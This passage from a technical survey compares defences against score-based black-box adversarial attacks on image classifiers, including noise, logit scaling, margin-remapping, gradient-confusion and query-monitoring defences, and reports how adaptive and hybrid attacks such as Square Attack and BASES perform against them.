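Results with LGV show that the surrogate has to be robust at the time of the attack. LGV is a transfer attack that makes varied copies of its surrogate by training it further at a high learning rate. When it started from a robust surrogate, this extra training removed the robustness entirely, and the attack fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on 81.3% of images but Swin-L on only 1.6%.

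A defence that blends a robust network with an ordinary one loses some of the robust network's protection. Under AutoAttack, such a blend was about as robust as Swin-L, but BASES with ordinary surrogates succeeded on 4.8% of images against the blend, compared with 1.3% against Swin-L.

### Noisy inputs and misleading scores

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute and usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Another approach takes less compute because it leaves the model unchanged and makes its outputs less useful to an attacker's search for adversarial examples.

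Random Noise Defense (RND), which Qin and colleagues proposed in 2021, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every image before the model classifies it. If a square changes the margin loss by less than the noise does, Square Attack keeps or rejects it almost at random.

*Random Logit Scaling* reports that RND reduced Square Attack's success on an ImageNet ResNet-50 from 100% to 85.9% with a noise level of 0.01 and to 75.5% with 0.02, at ε = 0.05 and 10,000 queries. The noise also lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 and 2.1 percentage points, respectively. An attacker who knows about the noise can reduce its effect by averaging the model's answers to repeated queries. On CIFAR-10, averaging ten queries per decision raised Square Attack's success against the lower noise level from 56.8% to 82.7%.

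Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), from 2022, keeps the predicted label and changes the scores to mislead the attacker. Its linear version divides the range of the margin into intervals of length τ and reverses the direction within each one. If the true margin is L, the reported margin is

D(L) = 2⌊L/τ⌋τ + τ − L,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With τ = 6, a true margin of 4 becomes 2, and a true margin of 1 becomes 5. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 4 to 1 sees the reported margin rise from 2 to 5 and discards a good change.

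An attacker who knows this can look for changes that raise the reported margin. AAA's developers therefore added a second version, based on a sine curve, in which the reported margin follows the true one in some stretches and reverses it in others. But two groups independently found that a search that changes direction whenever it stalls also gets past this version. In *Random Logit Scaling*, this search raised Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 45.8% to 81.4%, but the average number of queries per successful attack rose from 115 to 2,946.

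AAA barely reduces accuracy, and it improves calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On the same network, it lowered the expected calibration error from 0.027 to 0.022.

### Dashed Line Defense

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, published in February, look for a mapping that misleads an attacker in both directions. They also divide the margin into intervals of length τ, but cut each interval into narrow strips that alternate between two formulas. If b is the start of the interval and r = L − b is the distance from it, the reported margin is

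b + hτ + (1 − h)r in one set of strips, and b + hτ − hr in the other.

On the upper branch, a better image gets a lower reported margin, and on the lower branch it gets a higher one. With their settings of τ = 6 and h = 0.3, an attack might run as follows:

| True margin | Branch | Reported margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.15 | upper | 4.71 | current best |
| 4.00 | lower | 0.60 | keep |
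| 3.90 | upper | 4.53 | reject |
| 3.06 | lower | 0.88 | reject |

After the second image, every true margin between 0 and 4 has a reported value above 0.60. The search is stuck unless a single square takes the margin below zero.

Fu and colleagues analyze a version that chooses the branch at random, taking the upper one with probability p. They prove that an ordinary search succeeds against it with probability at most p^⌊(τ − s)/s⌋, even with unlimited queries, where s is the most that one step can change the margin. With p = 0.5 and s = 0.5, this bound is 0.5¹¹, or about 0.05%.

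In their tests, Square Attack still fooled a WideResNet-50 with this version on nearly 30% of images. The proof assumes that the image starts with a margin of at least τ and that every step is small, but Square Attack's early squares are large.

The next table gives the accuracy after the attack on 1,000 images that the undefended WideResNet-50 had classified correctly, with ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The last column uses the most damaging of four versions of Square Attack: the ordinary attack, one that changes direction when it stalls, and two that sometimes accept a worse image.

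| Defence | No attack | Ordinary Square Attack | Most damaging version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| RND, noise 0.01 | 97.4% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| RND, noise 0.02 | 95.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, linear | 100% | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA, sine | 100% | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 100% | 72.3% | 60.9% |

Dashed Line Defense held up best against adaptive attacks, including on two other networks. But all four versions of the adaptive attack are general search tactics that don't use the defence's formula. Nearly every true margin maps to a different reported value, so the protection depends on keeping the settings secret.

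The defence never changes the label, but it heavily distorts the confidence. A margin of 4 between the raw scores means that the top class is about 55 times as likely as the runner-up. If the defence reports that margin as 0.60, the top class looks only 1.8 times as likely. The defence is therefore unsuitable wherever people act on the confidence as well as the label.

### Random Logit Scaling

The defence in *Random Logit Scaling* (July 2026) multiplies all the raw scores by the same random factor m, drawn anew for each query. This raises the ratio between any two class probabilities to the power m, so the order of the classes stays the same.

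Suppose a two-class classifier assigns probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, a margin of 0.40. With m = 0.5 the reported margin is 0.21, and with m = 5 it is 0.97. Square Attack keeps the lowest margin it has seen, so one low draw of m early on can make many later, better images look worse.

The researchers' main comparisons used two ranges for m, from 0.5 to 10 and from 0.5 to 1,000. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, Square Attack's success fell from 100% to 59.6% with the narrow range and 48.5% with the wide one, with no loss of accuracy. In a test with the wide range, increasing the ordinary attack's queries from 1,000 to 10,000 raised its success only from 44.5% to 46.2%. But the expected calibration error on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 rose from 0.027 to between 0.040 and 0.045.

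The researchers also tested an attacker who averages the answers to repeated queries. With ten queries per decision, the success rate against the narrow range rose from 40.5% to 55.5%, and with 100 it reached 74.1%. The defence makes the attack require many more queries but does not stop it. The researchers acknowledge that it offers no guarantee and that an attacker could cancel the randomness by repeating queries enough times.

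### Gradient confusion

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, published in October, avoid randomness, so averaging has nothing to remove. For each query, their defence computes the gradient of the true margin f. It then looks for a probability vector ỹ, close to the true vector ŷ, whose margin f̃ has a gradient pointing as far away as possible:

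minimize ⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩ subject to ‖ŷ − ỹ‖₁ ≤ 0.5.

A final step restores the original top class if the change has displaced it. The exact problem is circular because the gradient of f̃ depends on the solution, so the defence solves an approximation. On ImageNet, it adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities.

Javeri and colleagues prove that a random search makes the wrong decision at a given step with probability at least θ/π, minus a correction that grows with the step size. The angle between the two gradients is θ. They measured average angles of 25° to 28° during Square Attack on CIFAR-10, which would make at least 14% to 16% of decisions wrong for very small steps. For AAA, the angles settled at 8° to 10°. The bound may be of little use for Square Attack itself, because its steps are large.

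Their comparison on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 1,000 queries, also shows that the average query count becomes misleading on a defended model. The last column counts each failure as 1,000 queries.

| Defence | Square Attack's success | Average queries, successes only | Average queries, all images | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 112 | 118 | – |
| RND, noise 0.01 | 80.5% | 179 | 339 | 1% |
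| Random Logit Scaling | 47.3% | 91 | 570 | 0% |
| AAA, sine | 43.4% | 82 | 602 | 0.1% |
| Gradient confusion | 30.7% | 11 | 696 | 0% |

The usual measure counts queries only for successful attacks. By this measure, Square Attack appears ten times as efficient against gradient confusion as against an undefended model, because it succeeds only on the easiest images. With failed attacks included, it needs about six times as many queries against gradient confusion as against the undefended model.

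The result was less clear on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, where Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images with gradient confusion and 26.7% with AAA. Gradient confusion also distorts the scores more than the other defences. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, it changed the probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling, 0.28 for AAA and 0.11 for RND. Gradient confusion adds about 15% to the time per prediction.

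Javeri and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks on ViT-B/16. Averaging succeeded on 24.0% of images and changing direction on 30.1%, both less than ordinary Square Attack. Neither is a serious test of this defence, because averaging identical answers only wastes queries and changing direction was designed for AAA. An attack designed for gradient confusion might do better than either.

### Counting similar queries

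Monitors such as Blacklight compare each new image with earlier queries, or with their fingerprints, and count the matches. The first query on a photograph has nothing to match, and a very low alarm threshold would also flag honest users.

An attack that needs two or three queries per image may therefore finish before the count is high enough to flag it. BASES averaged 1.2 queries in its untargeted ImageNet tests, so at least 80% of its successes came with the first query. Even a monitor that blocked every similar picture after the first would reduce BASES's targeted success only to its first-query rate, from 99.4% to 75.5% on DenseNet-121 and from 95.9% to 54% on VGG-19.

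Fu and colleagues point out that monitoring pushes attackers to use fewer queries and more computing time. That favours attacks such as BASES, which already use minutes of computation to avoid a query. Researchers have also shown that attackers can evade some monitors.

Monitors work better alongside other defences, because these make an attack send more similar images. Against the robust Swin-L, Square Attack failed on most pictures after sending 1,000 similar images for each. To average out the randomness of Random Logit Scaling, an attack has to send 10 to 100 copies of the same image for each decision, and the defence's developers note that this makes the attack easier to detect.

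### Which part of a hybrid attack each defence reaches

AAA, Dashed Line Defense, Random Logit Scaling and gradient confusion all keep the predicted label, so a transfer candidate that fools the undefended model also fools the defended one. These defences affect only the search that follows when a candidate fails. They do nothing against decision-based attacks, which use only the label.

Hybrid-Square averaged 117 queries on the ordinary ResNet-50, which suggests that about 95% of its candidates succeeded. If so, a filter on the scores could protect at most the other 5%. The tests of the three 2026 defences used only attacks without surrogates, so the reported drops in success do not show how well the defences would work against an attacker who has good surrogates.

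Altered scores should hurt some hybrid attacks more than others. GFCS needs true scores to check its steps, and LeBA and QueryNet need them to train their surrogates. BASES would no longer have reliable scores for adjusting its ensemble weights, but Cai and colleagues found that its candidates, tried in a fixed order, often fool victims that return only labels. RND also affects the transfer candidates because it adds noise to the image itself, but at a noise level of 0.01 against a perturbation of 0.05, it probably undoes few of them.

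Adversarial training affects both the transfer and query parts of a combined attack. With ordinary surrogates, at most about 3% of transfer candidates succeeded on the robust ResNet-50, so trying one first saves almost no queries, as Suya and colleagues had found on smaller images. Robust surrogates raise the success rate to about 9% on Swin-L. Neither a filter that preserves the label nor a monitor that detects repeated images would stop the successful candidates.
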